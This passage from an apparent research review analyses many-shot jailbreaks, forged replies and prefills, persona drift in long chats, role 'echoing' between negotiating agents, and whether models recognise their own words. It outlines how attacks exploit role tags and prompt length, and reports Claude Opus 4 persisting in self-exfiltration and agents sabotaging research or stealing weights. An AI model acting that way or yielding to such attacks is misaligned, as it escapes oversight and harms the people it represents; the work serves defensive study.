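| Discounted examples: −6 + ½√*N* | 5% | 12% | 50% | 144 |

A prior of −12 would also move the crossover to 144, so the numbers do not show that discounting is the stronger remedy. The two remedies have different side effects. A lower prior makes the persona harder to reach by any route, and if it comes from a general pull towards the default character, welcome personas become harder to reach too. A library assistant with such a pull might play a pirate half-heartedly at a children's story hour. Discounting text from the wrong source leaves the reader's own request for a pirate at full weight. But it offers no protection when the evidence for a bad persona comes from the right source,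 as when the reader spends an afternoon coaxing the assistant into one.

In this model, a long enough prompt can overcome either remedy unless the weight is zero. Constant steering towards the assistant changes the prior term. Activation capping, which acts only when the activations fall too low, has no exact counterpart in the equation.

An early experiment by Anil and colleagues suggests that how a model treats the examples can matter a lot. They first put 20 refusals in front of an attack with 205 examples, which lowered the attack's success rate on deception only from 61% to 54%. That is about what one would expect if the model were weighing 20 pieces of evidence against 205. When they instead warned the model, before and after the attack, that the text might be an attempt to trick it, the rate fell to 2%. The warning gave the model a reason to disregard the bad examples without adding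 any good ones. It could also have made the model more cautious in general, which would be a change in the prior. Anil and colleagues left its effect on harmless requests for later work.

### Forged replies in one message and in separate turns

Whether a many-shot attack involves role confusion depends on where the examples are placed. If an attacker pastes an entire dialogue into one user message, every forged reply carries the user's tag, so a model that represents those replies as its own has confused the roles. Developers can also use a programming interface to put the examples in separate turns with genuine tags. The forged replies then carry the assistant's tag, and it is not role confusion for the model to represent them as its own.

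The original attack on Claude 2.0 falls between these cases, because its dialogue was sent as a single query but used the labels from the model's training. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) separated the cases more cleanly by giving Llama 3.1 8B the same examples with its real tags and with made-up ones. On three sets of harmful questions, the likelihood of a harmful answer rose more slowly with the made-up tags as examples were added. On a fourth dataset, designed to elicit insults, the slope was the same for both. Anil and colleagues had tested changed labels only on insults, which may be why they saw no effect on the slope.

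On harmful questions, forged replies have more influence when genuine tags assign them to the assistant. The attack still worked to some extent with made-up tags, but this does not necessarily mean that the model treated the replies as its own. Users often teach a task by putting examples in a message, such as English words with their French translations, and a cooperative model continues the series. The model could treat a series of harmful answers the same way, even if it correctly identifies the user as their source.

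Bigelow and colleagues put their examples in separate, properly tagged turns. The model shifted towards the persona even though no tag conflicted with the text. This is a problem for account A, in which role and character share one representation, unless the model's representation of role also shifted. Nobody measured whether it did, but there was little to make it shift, because the forged replies were each just "yes" or "no" and had hardly any style that could make them sound like a user or a web page.

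Account B says that the model infers role and character separately from the same cues. The result with replacement labels seems to fit only part of this account. The model did infer both from the conversation, but it appears to have used different features of the text for each. It could tell which label was the assistant's from who asked and who answered, and what sort of assistant this was from what the answers contained. An answer about fraud identifies the speaker just as well as an answer about gardening.

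Account C, on which the failures are separate but one can contribute to the other, fits these results with the fewest additional assumptions. On this account, misreading the role of forged replies in a user message would raise their weight *γ*, while correctly tagged replies would have their full weight without any misreading. Researchers could test this by placing identical examples under user, tool and assistant tags, fitting *γ* for each, and using a role probe to measure how strongly the model represents the replies as assistant text. Account C predicts that *γ* will rise with that measurement. If steering the replies towards "user" lowered their Assistantness but left *γ* unchanged, the model would be learning its character from text it does not represent as its own. That result would be consistent with account B but not with account C.

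### Length, content and the drift of a request

The examples' content may matter less than the persona account implies. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Prompt length predicted success better than the number of examples did. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text was effective.

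Evidence about character cannot be the whole explanation, because a long record of harmless answers should favor the default assistant. Kim and colleagues propose that the model acquires a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. That would explain the effect of harmless answers, but less easily the effect of prose that answers no questions, which suggests that length itself also weakens the effect of safety training. In the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, *b* would then depend on the length of the prompt. That equation also allows only a steady rise in success, but success fell over part of the range before rising again.

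The main experiments of Kim and colleagues opened every prompt with an instruction designed to undermine the model's safety training. Under a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler may therefore have weakened the model's resistance to a persona that the opening instruction had already suggested. Length cannot explain the questionnaire results either. A model that had merely become unreliable would match a persona's yes-or-no answers about half the time, but the models that Bigelow and colleagues tested matched them nearly 100% of the time.

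Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured how repeated harmful examples shift the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used isolated harmful and harmless prompts to find the two directions along which the activations varied most, and these directions largely separated the two kinds of prompt. They then put increasing numbers of harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and tracked the activation at the request's last token. With one example, this activation lay among those of the harmful prompts. It moved closer to those of the harmless prompts as the number of examples rose to 2, 4 and 8, and lay among them at 16.

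Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In their analysis, reading *N* examples displaces the activation *Z* of the request roughly as a small step of training on those examples would:

*ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z · ∇L_i*,

where *L_i* is the training loss on example *i*, the gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and *η* is the size of the step. Because the formula divides the sum by *N*, it gives the average effect of an example. If the examples are alike, that average stays about the same as their number grows, so the formula does not explain why more examples cause more drift unless *η* grows too.

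The drift is consistent with a change of persona, but it occurs along directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. So the model may instead have stopped representing the request as harmful while its representation of the assistant stayed the same. Measuring the same activations along the Assistant Axis would help distinguish these explanations. If the position on the axis fell as the number of examples grew, the attack would be changing the character as well as how the model represents the request.

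### Reasoning models and current systems

Most of these experiments used models that answer without reasoning first. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested many-shot attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models. They gave the models arithmetic problems, told them to ignore a marked stretch of text, and filled it with examples of wrong answers. The longer the models reasoned, the less often the examples misled them, and in many cases the attack's success rate approached zero, even though the researchers had not trained the models against it.

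Reasoning seems to help a model discount text it has been told to ignore, which in the equation means a smaller *γ*. But the task made this unusually easy, because the prompt stated exactly which text to disregard and each problem had one right answer that the model could work out. Zaremba and colleagues note that their results do not address whether a model can tell the parts of its context apart. Where it was debatable whether an answer would break the rules, other kinds of attack still worked through loopholes, however long the models reasoned.

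Public results for the newest models seldom report many-shot attacks separately. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports four kinds of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, based on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The three models resisted most attempts but still produced 1,315, 620 and 1,282 harmful answers respectively. Single persuasive messages succeeded 3.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. These rates show that current models can still be broken, but they do not measure how quickly a model's resistance declines as examples accumulate.

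## Identity drift in long conversations and between AI agents

A model can also lose the character it is playing even when nobody is attacking it. Developers often assign a persona in the system prompt, such as a customer who wants to book a hotel room. After a few minutes of ordinary conversation, the model may stop behaving like a customer. Because such a persona exists only in the prompt, a model that drops it may be returning to its default assistant character.

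### Fading attention to the system prompt

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with a different system prompt. They wrote 100 prompts, some describing a character and others giving simple instructions, such as to reply in French. Each prompt came with a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. At every round, they asked the chatbot the test question in place of its partner's latest message, without letting the answer affect the real conversation.

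In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less, and the decline was significant within eight rounds. It also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only infer from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is fading attention. When a model writes token *t*, each of its attention heads distributes weights *α* over the tokens so far, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is

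*π(t) = Σ α_{t,i}*,

where the sum runs over the prompt's tokens. If a head attended to all tokens equally, the share for a 100-token prompt would fall steadily, from 10% at token 1,000 to 5% at token 2,000. In the head that Li and colleagues show, from the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They explain this with a simplified model in which a chatbot's own words stay within a narrow region of activation space and the other speaker's words widen it. If that is right, the partner's text weakens the prompt more than length alone does.

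As Li and colleagues acknowledge, these observations show only that drift and fading attention occur together. They also built a method that increases attention to the system prompt, and it balanced stability against general performance better than two alternatives. But this doesn't establish that fading attention causes drift, because strengthening the prompt could help regardless of what had weakened its effect. Fading attention to a system prompt also can't explain drift in conversations without one, such as those that Lu and colleagues tracked along the Assistant Axis. Fading attention is different from the fall in Systemness with position, too.

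### Invented memories

In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two agents running on the same model discuss 36 personal topics from a psychological study of how people become close. The agents had no assigned persona in this main experiment. After 12, 24 and 36 topics, the researchers gave the agents 14 questionnaires on personality, relationships, motivation and emotion, and tested whether the scores had changed. They ran 20 conversations with each of nine models.

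Larger models were generally less stable. LLaMA 3.1 8B showed no significant change on 23 of 40 scales, compared with 6 for the 70B version and 7 for the 405B version. The transcripts suggest this is because small models often replied that they were AIs, while large ones made up memories, regrets and relatives, which then became part of the context for their later replies. The persona selection model would predict drift in this case, since these details are evidence for a human character. However, the number of stable scales does not show how far scores moved on the others.

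Assigning a persona did not reliably increase the number of stable scales. GPT-4o had 5 stable scales without a persona and 2 or 6 with one, depending on the type of persona. LLaMA 3.1 405B had 7 without a persona and 10 or 16 with one.

### More than length

Later studies cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) confirmed that long conversations weaken the effect of instructions in several model architectures. Another study it cites attributes this to interference, arguing that attention has no way to favour the text that matters for the task as competing text builds up.

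*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models lost an assigned persona faster when users gave them tasks than when the conversation was about the persona. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens.

*ContextEcho* provides the most detailed evidence against gradual decay of the default assistant character. It copied the history of real coding sessions at several points and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer matched the usual assistant manner. The study compared this score with the score after meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone could not produce a difference.

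Across 57 sessions, the difference was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real history. The models still said they were AIs when asked. The change was mainly in their manner, including how readily they stated a preference.

The effect of a reminder also lasted longer than the attention account would suggest. A short exchange telling the model that it was an AI without preferences kept scores near the maximum for about 100 more messages. If text had less influence as more conversation followed it, the reminder's effect should have faded too. But the test was easy, because the reminder supplied almost exactly the answers that the judge scored highly.

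The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average difference was 0.17 points when scored by the main judge but only 0.04 when scored by five judges together. The effect also varies widely between models. In tests from September 2026, the difference scored by the main judge was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

### When the customer starts to sell

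AI agents can lose their assigned personas when they negotiate with each other. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) paired customer agents with seller agents to book hotel rooms, trade cars and arrange industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private goals. The study tested 22 customer configurations against three sellers in more than 2,500 conversations.

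"Echoing" occurs when an agent abandons its role and speaks or acts like its partner. In one hotel conversation, the customer agent told the hotel that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else. In a car sale, the buyer offered to include a backup camera and named a price for the whole car, and the dealer accepted. A customer agent running on OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy battery cells but wrote a full sales proposal, with a unit price and delivery terms.

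GPT-4o judged whether echoing had occurred, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations. Other judge models flagged more cases, so the reported rates may be too low. These ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in every type of deal.
- GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply deals.
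- GPT-4.1 echoed in 5–13% and GPT-5 in 2–10%.
- Llama 3.1 echoed in 11.5% in its 8B version and 9.1% in its 70B version, less often than many larger models.

In medical consultations between a doctor agent and a patient agent, most models never echoed, but Llama 3.1 8B did in 30% of conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps keep the roles separate.

Echoing is easy to overlook because the agents usually complete the transaction. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those. A customer agent that has begun to speak for the hotel can still book a room, but perhaps on worse terms for the person it represents.

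On average, the first slip came at turn 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues see this as a hint of fading attention, but most conversations ended within ten turns, so the slips came when the agents were closing the deal. At that stage the seller confirms the details, thanks the customer and offers further help, which gives the other agent the most seller's language to pick up. Having the agents chat about something else before they negotiate would show whether the length of the conversation matters or only the stage of the deal.

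### Remedies for echoing

Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and non-reasoning models in 37.7%, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Telling customer agents that they were not responsible for the hotel's success reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed within its range of 64–73%.

The most successful remedy required the agent to state its role in a separate field before each message. With this format, the GPT and Claude Sonnet models echoed in 9% of conversations. The researchers did not test the format on Gemini models, which included the worst performer, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the averages above.

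Another remedy often made the confusion worse. Every few turns, the software added a reminder of the agent's identity to the agent's own latest message in the history. The reminder was in effect a prefill, so agents treated it as an example of how they wrote and began to copy it into their replies.

### Misread role, returning assistant or imitation

An agent that echoes its partner might have mistaken the partner's words for its own, which would be role confusion. It might instead have read the roles correctly but slipped back into the default assistant character, which sounds much like a hotel clerk. It might also be imitating recent text.

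The best evidence that agents misread their roles comes from changing how messages are labelled. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, note that when two agents share one transcript with fixed labels, a label that is right for one agent can be wrong for the other. They relabelled the history for each agent so that its own messages always appeared as its own and the rest as its partner's. With the shared transcript, human reviewers found echoing in 9–82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. After relabelling, they found none, though an automatic judge still flagged 3–24%.

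The same relabelling had a much smaller effect on the stability of the personas. Luo and Laban asked the agents about their values, feelings and motives during the conversation and measured how far their answers moved from those they gave at the start. Relabelling reduced this drift significantly in eight of nine comparisons, but the effects were mostly small to moderate (Cohen's *d* of 0.05–0.75, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large). With correct labels, the agents almost stopped swapping roles, but their characters still drifted. Account C, which treats the two failures as separate, predicts roughly this pattern.

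Wrong labels probably do not explain the results of Shekkizhar and colleagues. Their software finds an agent's latest message by looking for the assistant tag, which suggests that each agent saw its own messages under the right tag. A model can still misread correctly tagged text, but other evidence from the study suggests that the agents were reverting to the assistant character. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents, whose role is closer to an assistant's. In one reasoning trace, a customer agent that had just booked a room thought about what "the user" would want to hear. It may have correctly identified the source of the hotel's messages but tried to serve the hotel as it had been trained to serve users.

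Neither clue is decisive, because the sellers ran on only three models, which the researchers chose partly for echoing little. Shekkizhar and colleagues also warn that the traces are often rationalizations of decisions made in other ways. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a similar idea, that without a human partner a model's character settles into whatever training reinforced most. Imitation must also play some part, since the chatbots that Li and colleagues tested picked up instructions unrelated to being an assistant.

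Changing how one agent talks could show whether its partner is imitating it or reverting to the assistant character. If the hotel agent talked like a sea captain, a customer agent that was imitating recent text would start to talk like a sailor, while one that had reverted to the assistant character would offer help in ordinary service language.

Testing whether the model misreads roles requires examining its activations, which Shekkizhar and colleagues did not do. Llama 3.1 8B would be a suitable model because it has open weights and echoes often enough to study. If misread roles cause echoing, a role probe should give the hotel's messages higher Assistantness when the customer is about to start echoing than in conversations where it never does. A high score alone would be weak evidence, since a hotel clerk's messages sound like assistant text from the start. If echoing instead comes from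 a return to the default character, the hotel's messages should keep their usual scores while the customer's replies move towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis.

### From assigned personas to the assistant character

Echoing rates do not measure how often models lose the assistant character. If the customer agents are reverting to that character as their default, a model with a stronger assistant character might echo more. Developers who want one model to be both a dependable assistant and a convincing customer may face a tradeoff.

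The influence of the model's own recent turns does seem to carry over. The large models that Choi and colleagues tested built on their own inventions, although nobody had assigned them a persona. *ContextEcho* had 23 models continue a session that Claude had written. For most of them, the "assistant" in the history was a different model, but many still adopted its manner. As with many-shot examples in properly tagged turns, this does not show whether a model takes the replies to be its own or only imitates them.

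### Does a direction keep its meaning?

The proposed tests rely on a probe or an axis measuring the same thing late in a conversation as at the beginning. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* gives reason to doubt this. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the "model" discussed its own consciousness or claimed spiritual powers.

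The probe still scored true answers to general science questions as more factual than false ones, but it came to do the reverse on questions about the topic of conversation. Scripts that Gemma had not written were enough to cause this reversal, while science fiction stories had much less effect. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

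The debate suggests that the probe was picking up what the current character would assert. That would make it a poor lie detector but not necessarily a poor measure of character. In the conversation about spiritual powers, Gemma also lost more accuracy on questions about what kind of system it was (from 90% to 63%) than on questions about general facts (from 99% to 95%).

A conversation could distort readings along a fixed direction *v* in two ways. First, it might add the same vector *δ* to every activation, which would change each reading by *v · δ* even if the character stayed the same. Comparing two replies at the same point in the conversation would remove that error. Second, the direction that encodes character might rotate by an angle *θ*. A given change in character would then move the reading by cos *θ* times as much as before, and past 90 degrees the reading would move the wrong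 way.

A direction can be unreliable even at the start. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a model detects that it is being tested, changing only the wording of the prompts that announced a test or ordinary use. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of just 0.37. The Assistant Axis should depend less on wording because it averages over hundreds of characters with several prompts each, but nobody has measured how much less.

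Two results partly answer the objection. *Don't Ask* (2026) took probes for four traits, trained on single replies, and tested them in ten-turn conversations. The researchers had each model rewrite a reply to show more or less of a trait, then removed that instruction before reading the activations. The probes ranked the two versions correctly for all 32 combinations of model and trait, and the difference was significant in 31. In the activation capping experiments, a fixed Assistant Axis also still changed replies as intended in the replayed conversations. But the reversal of steering that Lampinen and colleagues reported occurred in only one of their two long conversations, so a method that works in some conversations may still fail in others.

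*Don't Ask* used everyday topics, not the intense conversations in which models drift most. Researchers could repeat its check at turn 50 of a conversation about grief or consciousness. They would have the model answer once as its ordinary self and once as another character, then see whether the Assistant Axis still separates the answers. To test a role probe, they could insert the same neutral passage at that point under each role tag. If the probe no longer distinguished the copies, a late change in Assistantness would be weak evidence about how the model represents roles.

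## Whether a model can recognise its own earlier words

A model that behaves like the "assistant" in its history may have mistaken someone else's words for its own. Role tags do not prevent this, because a prefill, which is text someone else puts in the assistant's turn, carries the same tag as a reply the model wrote. The model can therefore read the tag correctly and still misidentify the writer.

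The mistake can affect character, since a model's apparent past replies are evidence of who it is. Anthropic saw a serious case in Claude Opus 4, which would generally continue trying to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had begun. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's diagnosis that the model deferred too much to "a past instance of itself".

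### An implanted word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether Claude models notice a single word inserted into their output. The model reads a sentence, for example about a painting that hangs crookedly, and is asked for the word that comes to mind. The experimenter fills in a random word such as "bread" as the model's answer, then asks whether the model meant to say it or it was an accident. Models usually answer that it was an accident.

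A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using the activations it computed just before the word, which already contain a prediction of what comes next. To tell these apart, Lindsey built a vector for "bread" by taking the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread and subtracting the average for 100 other words. Adding this vector to the activations on the sentence, without changing the text, made the model more likely to accept the word as intended. Sometimes the model also produced a made-up explanation of why bread had come to mind.

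Adding the vector to the later question instead of the sentence had no similar effect, so the timing mattered. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other models showed it to some degree. It was unreliable, like the other abilities Lindsey tested. In another test, the same two models noticed and named a concept Lindsey had added to their activations only about 20% of the time, and that test worked best at a different layer. Lindsey therefore thinks several narrow mechanisms are a more likely explanation than one general ability to introspect. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* goes further and warns that people are primed to read too much into such results.

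Style cannot explain the change in the model's answer, because the words stayed the same. However, the vector may have made "bread" seem like a fitting response to the sentence without creating anything like a remembered plan. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model can do that while associating the sentence with bread.

Even if it worked perfectly, such a check could not prove who wrote a word. A model computes the same activations before a word whether it then chooses that word or someone else supplies it, so comparing the word with those activations shows only how likely the model was to choose it. A forgery that closely matches what the model would have said should pass, and an unlikely word that the model itself picked might fail.

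### How often models notice longer passages

Wang and colleagues use "prefill awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell its own output from text that was inserted or edited. They first tested it with questions about everyday choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, because a model might reject a harmful prefill for being harmful. They kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as an earlier reply. They asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text, and had it answer immediately.

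Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the foreign reasoning, 35% of the foreign openings and 9% of the foreign earlier replies. It never labelled its own text as foreign. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected more of the reasoning (89%) and the openings (66%), but it labelled up to 4% of its own text as foreign. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of the foreign text.

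These rates depend heavily on the question. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, or read an explanation of how prefills work, its accuracy on earlier replies rose from near chance to about 70%. (This is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on foreign text and on its own, so guessing gives 50%.)

### Style, format and success

To see how much detection depended on style, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the prefills without changing their arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 in Opus 4.5, 5.7 in Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 in Haiku 4.5, but made no difference in Gemini 3 Flash. When the prefills imitated Opus 4.5's real replies, it detected only 6% of the reasoning it had not written and none of the other passages. But it disowned 93% of prefills in pirate dialect, while DeepSeek V3 disowned none.

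Some detections depended on even cruder cues. Outsiders cannot write into a closed model's hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the foreign reasoning in a visible block instead. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned such text, it cited odd structure 97% of the time, usually the visible block. Its success with foreign reasoning may therefore be weak evidence that it would notice a change to its hidden reasoning.

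Transcripts of longer tasks contain even more cues. Wang and colleagues had six models carry out coding tasks and hold ordinary chats, then asked each model which transcripts were its own. They did not ask Claude models to tell themselves from other Claude models. In a separate test, they replaced one reply in a conversation from a public dataset and asked models how likely that reply was to have come from a different source than the rest.

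| Model | Own or foreign coding session (balanced accuracy) | Own or foreign chat (balanced accuracy) | Replaced reply in a shared conversation (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7–86.3% | 49.3–58.7% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0–81.3% | 41.7–54.5% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.2–80.0% | 50.5–55.2% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0–58.2% | 53.5–74.0% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2–56.9% | 49.5–51.2% | 0.59 |
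| GPT-4o mini | 48.0–52.0% | 44.2–60.6% | 0.36 |

The ranges cover four wordings of the question. GPT-4o mini's AUC is below chance, so it treated genuine replies as more suspicious than replaced ones. Claude models did best on coding sessions and GPT-5.2 on chats, which is hard to explain if each model has a general ability to recognise its own writing. In the last column, the model only has to detect that one reply does not match the others, so that column does not measure self-recognition.

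In the coding sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed to "remember the whole thinking process". Opus 4.6, by contrast, denied having done most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden markers that the logging software had added to another model's messages. Removing these markers shifted its answers on chats by about 24 percentage points.

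Earlier research on self-recognition, as reviewed by Lindsey, also had mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their own writing from that of people and other models, and that this ability was associated with a preference for their own answers. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition. The models they tested chose whichever answer they rated best, which is similar to Gemini's tendency to claim good work as its own.

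Models also rarely use their ability to recognise their own words unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues told 14 models only to continue a conversation in which a reply had been replaced, fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4, when asked, gave an 85% probability that a reply was not its own because it was far more formal than the others. When told only to continue the same conversation, it adopted the formal style.

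### Disowning harmful words

A model may be more likely to deny intending a harmful reply than a harmless one, but the reason may be unrelated to whether it wrote the reply. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used prefills to make ten open models (3 to 70 billion parameters) answer requests they would normally refuse. They then asked each model Lindsey's question, whether it had meant to say that. On average, the models answered that they had intended 25.3% of these replies.

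To allow for models that claim everything, Nguyen and colleagues measured a recognition gap:

*Δ = P(claim | ordinary reply) − P(claim | prefilled reply)*.

Qwen3-14B labelled about 87% of its ordinary replies as its own, and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. This gap of 74.1 percentage points was the largest. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had little or no gap, and some labelled prefilled replies as their own more often than ordinary ones.

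Much of the gap seems to come from the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. Their explanations for rejecting a reply were mostly about safety. When Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models to remove the direction associated with refusal, the gap fell to nearly zero. Removing a random direction often reduced it too, so refusal may not be the only factor.

The wording of the question gives another reason for doubt. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three largest Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not someone had. Qwen3-14B could therefore answer that it hadn't meant a reply and also that nobody had tampered with it. The first answer may have expressed regret about the reply's content without judging its source.

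The same problem affects the most impressive detection rate in Wang and colleagues' paper. They gave models transcripts in which an AI agent sabotaged research or stole model weights, and Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. The test included no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so it can't show how often Opus would have disowned its own misconduct.

### Does recognition protect the character?

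Wang and colleagues say a model resists a prefill when it returns to its usual answers. They found almost no correlation between detection and resistance across models and types of prefill (*r* = 0.08). Rewording a prefill in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it but barely changed how often they resisted. If false words changed a model's character only when the model took them for its own, detection should have helped it resist.

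Detection and resistance are more closely connected within a single model. With foreign reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted in about half of all cases. The published shares imply that it resisted in roughly 69% of the cases it detected and 38% of those it did not. But the model was asked about authorship only after it had given its answer. If that answer contradicted an earlier passage, the contradiction was new evidence that the passage wasn't the model's own, so resistance may have led to detection rather than the reverse. When judging earlier replies instead of reasoning, Opus 4.5 cited a contradiction in half of the cases it detected.

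The difference between resistance and detection is clearer in a test with more serious questions. Wang and colleagues used prefills that endorsed power-seeking or gave plainly wrong moral judgements. With these in its reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. Almost none of its 493 resisting replies described the earlier text as someone else's. The model treated the question as a trick or the text as its own mistake, in one case writing that its first response had overthought the matter "to an absurd degree".

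A strong character can therefore survive false words that the model accepts as its own. In terms of the many-shot equation, Opus 4.5 seems to have had a low prior for a power-seeking persona, and one foreign passage was not enough evidence to overcome it. Detecting foreign text also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. When the text opened an answer about an everyday choice, Opus 4.5 flagged it but still followed it in 28% of cases.

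Accounts B and C explain this separation more easily than account A does, but it does not show which of the two is right. Lindsey's method could help decide between them. Researchers could insert a sneering reply into an assistant's history and, in half of the runs, add a matching vector just before it so that the model accepts the reply as intended. They would then ask about something unrelated. Account C predicts more sneering when the model accepts the reply, whereas on account B the wording could have the same effect whether or not the model accepts it. Some runs should include the vector without the reply, because the vector alone might make the model sneer.

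### Taking one's own words for the user's

The opposite mistake is to attribute one's own words to someone else. Ye and colleagues describe Claude's habit of writing text that sounds like a user's command and then obeying it, which may be an example. Claude generates this text itself, in the assistant's turn. If it really mistakes the text for the user's, the style must outweigh both the role tag and any trace of having intended the words.

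Alternatively, Claude might correctly represent the text as its own but treat it as a plan that the user has already approved. A role probe could help distinguish this from a mistake about the source, since only the mistake should give the command high Userness. In either case, developers do not have to rely on the model's judgement. The software around an agent can identify which tokens the model generated, so it can require a message from a real user before allowing a consequential action.

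Models would be less likely to make this mistake if they kept their own states separate from the user's. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie internal states specifically to the assistant rather than to the user or anyone else in a transcript. In the debate that Lampinen and colleagues studied, however, the same direction seemed to describe whichever side was talking. If character works the same way, a model that misjudged whose turn it was could apply the wrong speaker's traits to itself.

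### The cost of suspicion

Ye and colleagues contrast people, who know that their thoughts are their own because thoughts do not arrive through the ears, with models, which have only a tag to go by. Some models can still tell that text with an assistant tag is not theirs, an ability called prefill awareness, but most of the evidence suggests that they rely on cues in the text, such as an unfamiliar voice, a strange format or a contradiction. A model that relies on these cues is judging style, as it does when it mistakes forged reasoning for its own. Lindsey's experiment is the main exception, and it involved single words unrelated to the sentence before them.

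Suspicion can also make a model rely less on its own words, which Ye and colleagues fear could happen with reasoning. Wang and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they warned Opus 4.5 in the system prompt that some of its text might not be its own. The warning raised detection by 24–28 percentage points and resistance by 17–45, but the model also abandoned unaltered replies more often, in 12% of cases rather than 1%. The test concerned answers about everyday preferences, so the effect on long chains of reasoning could be larger or smaller.

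Training models to give correct answers about their own replies has not solved the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to claim ordinary replies and reject prefilled ones. The models became more accurate on the question they had trained on, but not on the question about tampering. Most of them also became more likely to comply when a prefill pushed them towards a harmful answer, even though they had learned to disown such replies afterwards.

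## Marking the role of every token: does it protect the character?

Models don't reliably identify who wrote a passage, even though the software around them has a record of where every token came from. Role tags give the model this information only at the boundaries between messages. A role embedding adds it to every token, so a forged assistant reply deep inside a long user message is still marked as user text.

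Ackerman and Panickssery's January 2025 pilot experiment on Llama 3 is still the most direct test of whether role embeddings protect a model from taking on a bad character. They tested the embeddings against many-shot attacks because ordinary safety training had only delayed such attacks.

### Writing the role into the activations

The more thorough version of the pilot changed the residual stream at every layer except the last. If *r* is a vector of length one for a token's true role and *q* is the vector for the other role, the activation *h* becomes

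*h′ = h − (h · r) r − (h · q) q + s‖h‖ r*.

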